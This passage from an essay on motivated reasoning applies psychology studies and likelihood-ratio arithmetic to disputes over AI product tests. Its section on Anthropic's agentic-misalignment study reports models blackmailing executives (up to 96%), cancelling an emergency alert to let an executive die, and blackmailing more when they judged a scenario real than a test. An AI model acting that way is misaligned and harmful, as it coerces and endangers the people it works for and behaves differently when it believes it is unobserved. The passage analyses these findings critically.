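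Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, describe motivated reasoning as a choice between two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim, and they can nearly always find something in its favour. When a claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?", and nearly every study has some flaw that lets them answer no. Either question may be sensible in itself, but the bias comes from switching between them depending on whether the claim is welcome.

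Dawson and colleagues tested this on a logic puzzle that about four people in five usually fail. Checking a rule of the form "if p, then q" requires looking for a case of p without q, but most people look for cases that fit. A questionnaire classed 44 Cornell students as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings are. Each student then had to check a claim that everyone in one of these groups dies early. They saw four cards, each standing for one person, labelled "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death", and chose two to turn over. If the claim was about people with high lability, the right choices were "high lability" and "late death".

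Only 10% of the students chose correctly when the claim concerned the other group, compared with 46% when it predicted their own early death. Wanting to reject the claim made them better at testing it. A vendor's engineers may therefore be quite good at finding the real flaw in a critic's test, and a hostile critic may be quite good at finding the flaw in theirs, so the objector's motive is a poor reason to ignore an objection.

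### Harder scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts two experiments by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez. In one, published in 1992, participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never did. Those who thought a colour change meant good health waited longer before accepting the result than those who thought it meant disease. In the other experiment, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. When they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards.

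The most famous experiment tested how people judge scientific studies. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value but examine disconfirming evidence critically, which they called biased assimilation. They picked 48 Stanford students, half firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Every student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not by itself explain the students' reactions.

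The students rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. After seeing only a summary of each result, both groups said their views had moved in the direction of the evidence. That changed once they read the details, including published criticisms of each study. Opponents who had read the study that found deterrence now said it had moved them further against the death penalty. By the end, both groups reported holding their original views more strongly.

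In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and again found that both sides gave higher ratings to the study that supported their view. The gap was 3.2 points for supporters (3.1 in the original) and 2.8 points for opponents (1.8 in the original). This replication strengthens the evidence for biased assimilation.

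The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart is much weaker. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarisation when researchers measured opinions before and after instead of asking people how far they had moved. In their larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that reading mixed evidence did make people's positions more extreme, but infrequently.

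People can therefore rate a study lower and still be influenced by it. We should expect this if they are reasoning well, though it seems odd if they are protecting a cherished belief.

### Why doubting a surprising study can be rational

By the 1970s, as Kunda recounts, critics had pointed out that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without any motive. The participants might have found the welcome conclusion more plausible because of what they already believed. Ditto and Lopez's result could be explained the same way. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so a person who is told that a healthy person's strip turns green has reason to suspect the strip if hers doesn't.

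Suppose a satisfied user thinks there is a 10% chance that an app has a serious fault, and a disappointed user thinks there is a 90% chance. Both think a tester is 80% likely to be reliable. A reliable tester always reports the truth, while an unreliable one has a 50% chance of reporting a fault whether or not there is one. The tester then reports a fault.

Out of 100 possible cases, the satisfied user expects 8 in which a reliable tester reports a real fault and 10 in which an unreliable tester reports a fault by chance. She expects only one of those 10 reports to be true. So of the 18 reports, 8 come from a reliable tester and 9 are true. The same calculation for the disappointed user gives the other column.

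| | Satisfied user | Disappointed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault, before the report | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a fault, after it | 50% | 99% |
| Trust in the tester, before the report | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in the tester, after it | 44% | 88% |

These two people now disagree sharply about the tester, much as the Stanford students disagreed about the studies, and neither has done anything wrong. Accusing the satisfied user of rejecting the tester just because she dislikes the result would be unfair. But she has also moved a long way towards believing that the fault exists. If she had called the tester unreliable and stayed at 10%, she could not have used this calculation to justify it.

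Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that how strongly a study supports a conclusion depends partly on which other explanations of its results one knows about. Someone who examines an unwelcome study for longer will tend to find more of these explanations. Kelly concludes that she is then right to give the study less weight, even if she would never have looked so hard at a welcome one. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

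Kelly's argument applies to the study the reader examined closely, but not to the one she accepted without scrutiny. If she knows she looked for flaws in only one of them, she should expect the other to have flaws she hasn't found. Lord and colleagues' main complaint was likewise that people draw undue support for their views from evidence they have examined unevenly.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, used probability models to show that two people with different background beliefs can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) pointed out a problem with the usual experiments on political bias. Researchers randomly assign people to read evidence that either suits their party or doesn't, and attribute any difference in response to party loyalty. But evidence that suits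 someone's party usually also fits what they already believe about the facts, so random assignment changes both at once and the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

### Which experiments can isolate the motive

An experiment that separates a motive from a prior belief has to vary one while holding the other constant. In 1987, Kunda tried this by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot didn't show the same doubt, which suggests that the women weren't doubtful just because they knew more reassuring facts about coffee. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as mild. This is better evidence of motive, although it assumes that men and women started with the same beliefs about caffeine.

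Another method is to assign the motive at random. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was a green cab. People judging how likely this is usually ignore how few of the city's cabs are green. In an experiment that Kunda describes, some participants had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer. They took the number of green cabs into account, and so thought it less likely that the cab was green. Since the role gave them no new facts, prior beliefs can't explain the change. But playing the lawyer may only have made them think harder, and in this case it improved their reasoning.

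A much-cited line of research suggested that skill at reasoning makes motivated reasoning worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed people a table of results whose obvious reading was wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%), but the figure of 223 on its own makes gun control look bad.

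Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of figures. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. Answers split along political lines when the same figures were about a gun ban, and the split was wider among those who were good with numbers. The researchers concluded that such people used their skill selectively, to reach the result that suited their politics.

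Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect of numerical skill. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning but no effect of numerical skill on it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found no extra polarisation among highly numerate people. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans read pandemic data about equally well whichever side it favoured. In emails printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that a study with a smaller and less varied sample should not count as a failed replication.

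Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each person read a table about one of five political topics. People who were better with numbers were more often right, by about the same margin whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. The evidence therefore goes against Kahan's idea that clever people are the most biased.

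Stagnaro and colleagues did find a simpler bias. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. When the researchers adjusted for each person's prior beliefs about the topic, the gap shrank only to 8.1 points. This is fair evidence that something besides prior belief contributed to the gap. It is not conclusive, because survey questions measure beliefs only roughly, and whatever they miss can look like the effect of political identity.

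Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this difficulty by fitting the evidence to each person's beliefs. In one question, participants learned that there had been 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008 and estimated the figure for 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants said how likely it was to have come from True News.

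Suppose someone guessed 50 and the message says the answer is greater. True News sends that message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. She has just said that these are equally likely, so:

likelihood ratio = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

The message carries no information about its source, so a reasonable person's trust in it should not depend on which way it points. Strong political views can't explain a difference in trust, because her guess already includes them. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner multiplies the odds by an extra factor, which is above 1 for welcome messages and below 1 for unwelcome ones.

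The main analysis covered 897 Americans who preferred one of the two main parties. On political topics, they thought welcome messages were 9 percentage points more likely than unwelcome ones to come from True News. The difference appeared on eight of the nine topics, was larger among stronger partisans and was replicated a year later. People also trusted the false messages about 6 points more than the true ones. Thaler attributes this to their guesses already being wrong in the direction they preferred, so that a false message placed the answer even further that way. People did not trust false messages more on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

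Thaler's experiment is the best evidence here that wishes alone can change whom people trust, and it gives an idea of how much. Participants on average gave a message a 57% chance of being true, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. The odds they gave welcome messages were therefore about 1.45 times the odds they gave unwelcome ones. A bias of that size is equivalent to a weak piece of evidence, and would weaken the effect of a good test result without cancelling it. But people may care much more about their jobs or savings than about murder statistics, so the effect could be larger in a dispute over a product.

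The method depends on people reporting their honest middle guess, and Thaler found no sign that they deliberately misreported it. The method's main practical drawback is that it works only with messages designed to be uninformative. It can't be used on a real test report, because a real report should change people's minds.

### Resistance to evidence without a motive

A different approach is to ask whether someone has failed to take in good evidence, whatever the reason. The philosopher Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, describes a detective who finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and his written confession. The detective cannot bring himself to believe that the butler did it, because they are friends. Simion discusses this case of motivated reasoning alongside others with different causes, such as an anxious woman who suspends judgement on vaccines because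 "scientists sometimes get it wrong", and a man who ignores correct directions because he distrusts women.

According to Simion, these people all have the same malfunction. The function of our cognitive systems is to produce knowledge, which requires taking in easily available evidence, much as lungs have to take in air. For Simion, evidence is a fact that a person is in a position to know and that makes a claim more probable for them. A person who fails to take it in is malfunctioning even if wishful thinking plays no part.

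This lets one criticise a response to evidence without guessing at anybody's feelings. It also limits how far a strong prior can excuse doubt, since the detective's years of friendship don't outweigh a confession, fingerprints and bloody gloves. But Simion's examples work because the reader already knows that the evidence is excellent, whereas in most product disputes people disagree about how good the evidence is. The test behind Full Fact's list used a developer channel, which was a real reason to doubt that the list showed how the Gemini app behaves. An engineer who still blames the users when their own monitoring clearly shows a fault is much closer to the detective.

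### The bias blind spot

People see this kind of failure far more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this the bias blind spot after finding that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. This follows from Kunda's account. Someone who checks herself for bias finds the facts and arguments she has assembled, but not the ones that never came to mind. When she looks at an opponent, she sees a possible motive for bias, such as a salary or a grudge.

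Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that research has found motivated reasoning in expert scientists too, and that seeing it only in people who disagree with us may itself be motivated reasoning. The accusation also tends to make disputes angrier. MacCoun (1998) observed that people who call a professor's work biased usually say it with the indignation they would show at a broken moral rule, rather than calmly.

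Ethical Systems' *Motivated Reasoning* (2020) recommends giving someone the job of dissenting and making rules clear enough that nobody can describe the same act in two ways. The timing of such measures matters, because in experiments that Kunda reviews, people who learned they would have to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully only if they learned it before seeing the evidence. This is another reason for a vendor and a critic to try adversarial collaboration, in which they would agree on what counts as a failure before anyone runs the test.

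### Vendors' staff, critics, users and investors

None of the experiments above was about an AI product, but there is no obvious reason why people would be less prone to motivated reasoning about one. NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* (2025) lists a British study in which 504 people rated 4,963 news messages and showed motivated reasoning on non-political topics as well as political ones.

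Users and investors have a stake in product disputes, as vendors and critics do. One paying user may want to feel that the subscription was worth the money, while another may prefer to blame the model for a bug in his own code. Investors who own shares in the vendor hope the fault is imaginary, but short sellers want it to be real because they profit when the share price falls.

A person with no motive to reject a study may still have trusted it more if it had come out the other way. The satisfied user in the example trusts the tester at 44% after a bad report and would have trusted it at 88% after a good one. Asking whether someone would have accepted the opposite result is therefore a weaker test for bias than it seems, though a popular one. It works better when the person had already committed to the method. For example, a vendor applies two standards to one method if it advertises scores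 obtained through its API and then dismisses a critic's test for using the API. So does a critic who calls for an independent audit and rejects the auditor once the product passes.

An opinion that doesn't change as evidence accumulates can also be a sign of motivated reasoning. Engineers who have watched a model pass hundreds of internal tests can reasonably doubt one bad report more than an outsider would. But if twenty independent reports leave them exactly as confident as before, those tests are no longer a good explanation for their confidence. The same concern applies to a critic whose opinion of a product stays the same through a year of clean results.

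The caffeine study suggests comparing people who have the same information but different stakes. If engineers who own shares in the company dismiss logs that worry engineers who don't, that points to motive. Such comparisons are hard to find, partly because people choose their stakes. Many employees joined the company because they already thought the product was good, many critics took up the subject after seeing it fail, and short sellers bet against companies they already distrusted. Their opinions would match their interests even if the interests had no effect on them. A change of opinion is more revealing when the person's stake has changed and the evidence hasn't, as when an investor finds users' complaints convincing only after selling the shares.

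## When evidence may be dismissed as contaminated

An investor who wants to ignore a complaint about a product can usually find something wrong with the test behind it, and sometimes the test really is bad. His motive for looking is not evidence either way, so someone has to examine the alleged flaw.

Evidence is contaminated if the process that produced it would probably have given the same result whether or not the claim is true. Showing this is a form of undercutting, so it doesn't show that the claim is false. The reading on a bathroom scale stuck at 80 kilograms is no reason to think that its owner weighs 80 kilograms, but he may still weigh that much.

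### How tests of AI products go wrong

Test conditions may not represent ordinary use, as with Full Fact's use of a developer channel. Leading prompts are another common problem, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A chatbot asked whether its maker has secretly downgraded it may say yes even if nobody has changed it.

Selected cases can make almost any product look good or bad. If an app gets one answer in a hundred wrong, a thousand runs will give a critic about ten errors to post online and the vendor about 990 successes to advertise.

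The measuring instrument may also be faulty. A grading program may mark correct answers wrong or fail to distinguish a refusal from a mistake. People may also distrust measurements made by an AI model, as some did in 2026 when a complaint about the coding assistant Claude Code relied on Claude's analysis of transcripts.

Leaked test answers usually make an AI product look better than it is. If a model's training data included a test's questions and answers, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for signs of this in scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 exams were no harder, but the AI models did worse. One explanation is that the older questions were in the training data.

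Finally, the source may have an interest in the result. This charge is the easiest to make, since nearly everyone in a dispute about an AI product has such an interest, and it proves less than the others.

### Why an interest is not a refutation

Suppose a vendor announces that its app has passed an internal test and publishes nothing else. The announcement is testimony, so the only reason to believe it is that the vendor said it. A vendor that would lose money by admitting a failure is more likely to announce a pass even if the app failed. That moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, so the announcement deserves less weight.

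A listener can check an argument without having to trust the person making it. If a vendor complains that a critic's grading program marks correct answers wrong, and anyone who runs the program can see that it does, the vendor's reasons for complaining don't matter. Likewise, once several strangers have run a published test and got the same result, nobody has to rely on the word of the person who ran it first.

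*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) concludes that language models' mistakes on long, repetitive tasks need not be failures of reasoning, a finding that model makers would welcome. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, that Google paid for the computing through an award to Raju's institute, and that two of the three models studied are Google's. Raju and Netrapalli also published their data and reported that their formula failed completely when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. Readers have some reason to wonder how the two chose their tasks, but can check the formula against the published data without trusting either researcher.

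An interest in the outcome can still distort the evidence, because a reproducible result may be the only favourable one out of twenty. That is a reason to ask what else the researchers ran, but not to think the published result is false.

### How much a possible flaw should matter

Usually nobody knows for certain whether a test was contaminated. The arithmetic of likelihood ratios can deal with this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is faulty, which is odds of 3 to 7. (The numbers are invented.) A tester then reports a fault. Such a report is 80% likely if the product is faulty and 10% likely if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 8:

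3/7 × 8 = 24/7, or a probability of 77%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the test was contaminated, and that a contaminated test reports a fault 80% of the time whether or not the product is faulty. If the product is faulty, a report is still 80% likely. If the product is fine, the chance of a report is the average of 10% and 80%, which is 45%. The ratio falls to 80/45, or 1.78, and the probability of a fault falls to 43%.

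Three such tests, each with an independent 50% chance of a flaw, have a combined ratio of 1.78 × 1.78 × 1.78, or about 5.6. That brings the probability back to 71%.

The result is very different if the three tests share one possible flaw, for example because all three testers used the same grading program. If the product is faulty, the chance of three reports is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, with or without the flaw. If the product is fine, the chance is 51.2% with the flaw and 0.1% without it, for an average of about 25.7%. The ratio for all three reports is therefore only about 2.

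| Evidence of a fault | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| One sound test | 8 | 77% |
| One test that may be contaminated | 1.78 | 43% |
| Three tests with independent possible flaws | 5.6 | 71% |
| Three tests sharing one possible flaw | 2.0 | 46% |

A hundred reports from testers who all used the doubtful grading program would still leave the probability at 46%, because there would still be a 50% chance that the program accounted for all of them. Ten tests with independent possible flaws would raise the probability to 99%. A fourth tester who used a different grading program would therefore add more evidence than any number of testers who used the same one.

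Reports aren't flawed just because they share a source. In an example from *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (Muñoz, 2018), Alice reports that Bob said something, then shows you Bob's letter. You no longer need Alice's word, but the letter hasn't discredited her, since it shows that she was right. Likewise, a reader who finds that three articles describe the same test needn't think worse of the journalists.

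Like any undercut, doubt about a test weakens the evidence but doesn't make it support the opposite conclusion. Even if the test in the example were certainly contaminated, the probability would only go back to 30%. The exception is when a determined critic with plenty of time could produce only a rigged test, which suggests that the honest tests found no problem. But this is new evidence about the product, and it needs its own support.

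### Lessons from cross-examination

The arithmetic shows why an accusation of contamination is powerful, since a 50% chance of a flaw removed most of a good test's value as evidence. It doesn't show when someone is entitled to assume a chance that high. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, because lawyers regularly attack testimony by attacking the witness.

In *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that cross-examination aims mainly at higher-order defeat, which means weakening a belief by showing that the person behind it was unreliable. They describe several ways in which this happens:

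- A judge may set testimony aside or warn the jury about it. In the English case *R v. Turnbull* (1977), a witness had seen the suspect only briefly, from a distance and under dim streetlights.
- A lawyer may cut the link between the testimony and the conclusion. After a student died in Bogotá in 2010, Wilmer Ayola testified that he had seen people attack him, but work records put Ayola on duty as a security guard far away.
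- Reasons for distrust may outweigh testimony that still has some value. At O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, Detective Mark Fuhrman denied using racial slurs, and the defence had tapes of him using them.
- A witness may turn out to have been in no state to judge. In a Canadian murder case, David Gillispie reported overhearing an incriminating remark, then admitted that he had been very drunk. He hadn't mentioned the remark in his first statement to the police.

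The Simpson example also shows the limits of attacking a source. The tapes were good evidence that Fuhrman would lie under oath, so it was right to give less weight to his account of finding a bloody glove on Simpson's estate. But the blood on the glove was physical evidence, and dismissing it required the further claim that somebody had planted it. The tapes made that claim more plausible but did not establish it.

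De Benedetto and Peruzzi discuss ordinary witnesses and leave experts for later work, but two of their observations apply equally well to people who test AI products. Judges weigh the results of cross-examination against the original testimony rather than automatically treating the testimony as worthless. A real defect in a witness's position also doesn't depend on which side the testimony helps. For example, a street too dark for a witness to recognise the defendant is also too dark for the witness to be sure that the robber was someone else.

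These cases suggest four tests of whether a charge of contamination is fair. First, the charge is about a specific flaw, such as "the street was dark", rather than a general complaint like "you can't trust him". Second, other people can check it, as they could check Ayola's work records. Third, the flaw would have changed the result, which rules out most spelling mistakes and many real but minor errors of method. Fourth, the person who makes the charge applies it equally to evidence they welcome.

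A charge of contamination that fails these tests may still be true, but it gives other people little reason to think so. If they put the chance of contamination at 5% instead of 50%, the fault report in the example leaves them 72% confident that the fault is real, instead of 43%.

### Anthropic's blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Its summary, reproduced in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), describes tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, the researchers put each model in an imaginary company, gave it a mission and a threat to that mission, and let it discover that it could remove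 the threat by blackmailing a colleague. All the models did so at least sometimes. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that the highest rate was 96%.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the study on television in April 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted. He said blackmail was "really the only logical result" in the final scenario, so the model was following instructions, not scheming. He gave no source for the figure of 200.

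The researchers had already conceded part of this. They wrote that they had designed the prompts to force the models to choose between failing and doing harm. They also warned that the prompts put the important facts unusually close together, which may have drawn attention to blackmail, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

Sacks's charge is specific, and people can check some of it. The code is public, so anyone can run or change the final prompts, although these don't show how many earlier versions there were. If the figure of 200 is right, whether it would have changed the result depends on what one takes the study to show.

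The charge is very damaging if the claim is that models readily resort to blackmail in all sorts of situations. If only one scenario in a hundred would lead a model to blackmail someone, a researcher who tried 200 scenarios at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. If one in ten would, success would be practically certain. Finding a scenario that works after 200 attempts therefore hardly distinguishes a model that blackmails rarely from one that does it ten times as often, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.15. The ratio would be even closer to 1 if the researchers improved their prompts as they went along.

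If the claim is only that these models will, in some situations, blackmail someone without being told to, the number of attempts doesn't matter, because a blackmail message from the 201st prompt is still an example. If the researchers adjusted their prompts while watching one model, the behaviour of the other fifteen is a fairer test, because nobody had fitted the prompts to them.

Sacks's other point, that the scenario left the models no alternative, doesn't fit the results well. The researchers also built a harsher scenario in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their results from 100 runs per model. Most models cancelled the alert more than half the time, but GPT-4.5 Preview did so in 7% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Those two models faced the same situation and nearly always did something else.

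Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* reports that the prompt in the harsher scenario forbade misuse of the alert system, so the models were not simply obeying orders. Written instructions not to endanger people reduced blackmail and corporate espionage but did not end them. The researchers also ran a control version in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and left out any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the models would have cancelled any alert.

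Willison notes that the researchers checked whether the models behaved differently when they suspected a test. Claude blackmailed people much more often in runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real than in runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as something Claude did only because it suspected a test, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what produced its answer.

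An artificial scenario can thus show that a behaviour is possible, which models are more prone to it under the same conditions, and whether a safeguard reduces it. It can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. That depends on two numbers:

rate in use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model misbehaves when it does

The study measured only how often blackmail occurred in situations designed for the test. Even with a 96% rate, blackmail could be very rare in practice if such situations almost never arise. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends this kind of test while accepting that the scenarios are "somewhat contrived". Car makers crash cars into concrete walls for a similar reason, and the number of cars wrecked in those tests isn't an estimate of road deaths.

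Sacks also said that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". This counts against the idea that the danger was common by April 2026, but it gives no reason to distrust the study. Its strength depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported such a case, and vendors hold most of the records.

Everyone in the dispute should judge welcome and unwelcome evidence by the same standard. Someone who rejects the study because its scenarios were artificial should also be unimpressed when a model passes an artificial safety test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for taking risks seriously, but it also reported bad behaviour by its own product, and anyone can use the public code to check its counts. Its description of the behaviour as "deliberate strategic reasoning" deserves more caution, because counting blackmail messages doesn't show whether a model intends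 anything.

### Apple's puzzles and the "illusion of thinking"

In the same month, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple set off a dispute about whether AI models can reason. They tested models that write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger, partly to avoid leaked answers. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

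The models handled small stacks well, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks. Close to that point they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The most damaging objection concerned a different puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The first version of the paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. The grading program failed every model on them and would have failed a perfect reasoner too, so these results had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The objection clearly passes all four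 tests. It is specific, anyone can check the mathematical proof, and it voids those scores whichever side they help.

The objection became famous through *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen meant as a joke and credited mostly to Claude Opus. The Decoder reported his surprise at how many people took it seriously. The piece contained mistakes, but *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) pointed out that it also identified real problems with Apple's paper. The puzzles were impossible even though the objection came from a poor source, a joke in defence of AI models written largely by an AI model.

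Lawsen's other main objection was that the models had reached their output limit. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Fifteen disks would then need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600. An early version of Lawsen's piece said the models had room for at most six or seven disks, because it assumed that they write out the whole list again at every step. After readers objected, he raised the number to 12 or 13 and acknowledged that most models had collapsed well before that. He then argued that they were choosing to stop early.

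Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) offers better evidence for that idea. Chan reran part of the experiment and found that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then output a wrong answer without working it out.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that the models usually made their first mistake early, for example at about move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, with plenty of room left. This answers the objection about hard limits, but it is a weaker answer to Chan, because a model that skips the working may well go wrong early.

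Lawsen had also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This was weaker evidence of reasoning than it looked, because such programs are common in textbooks and the models had probably seen many of them in training. The concern about leaked answers that people raise when a model does well on AIME applies here too.

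Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer could be too long, and tested each puzzle size ten times. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only puzzles that have a solution, and the model solved some with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the objection about impossible puzzles was right, but output limits explained at most part of the Hanoi result.

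Later researchers mostly accept that the collapse happened but dispute its cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to a half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. Results on long puzzles can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. When Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and asked models only to look up numbers and keep a running total, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

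Raju and Netrapalli came to a similar view of the Tower of Hanoi itself. They gave models a simple rule for finding each move and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve their formula predicts if small errors build up over a long text. The good fit doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused the collapse. But the models can't have failed because they were unable to discover the solution, since they already had the rule.

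Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went on to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model that saw only the current position, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, then:

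chance of choosing the right move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winning move needs a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 100 million. This holds only if the votes are independent, which is also what makes repeated fault reports valuable. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw out badly formatted or otherwise suspicious answers, which they thought signaled mistakes that several copies might share. Their success shows that the collapse wasn't a limit on what people can build out of such models, but because the researchers broke the task into steps themselves, it doesn't show that one model could have solved the whole puzzle alone.

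The Hanoi collapse was a real finding about the models of early 2025, but later evidence has weakened the claim of a fundamental barrier. Researchers have since reported that newer models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, succeed at planning problems with stacks of blocks. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the models' reasoning gets longer as the plans do, whereas in Apple's experiments it got shorter near the collapse.

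The remaining dispute is largely about the meaning of "reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues count executing a known procedure exactly as part of reasoning, and compare their tests to a mathematics exam without a calculator. According to Chan, the psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve an eight-disk tower reliably. Chan replies that a person who had to write out 1,023 moves by hand would almost certainly make a mistake too, and would do better to write a program.

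## How distrust splits people into opposing camps

The objections to Anthropic's blackmail study and Apple's puzzles came after publication, when people could check them against the evidence. A speaker can also discredit evidence before the audience sees it. A user who complains that a chatbot has got worse may add that the company will deny it. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may warn friends that the labs will exaggerate the danger to sell their products. When the denial or the alarming report arrives, listeners already have a reason to ignore it.

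Such warnings may help turn ordinary disagreement into polarisation, but a group can split without them. Philosophers have built models in which honest people who share all their data end up in opposing camps only because they trust each other less when they disagree.

### Warnings about evidence to come

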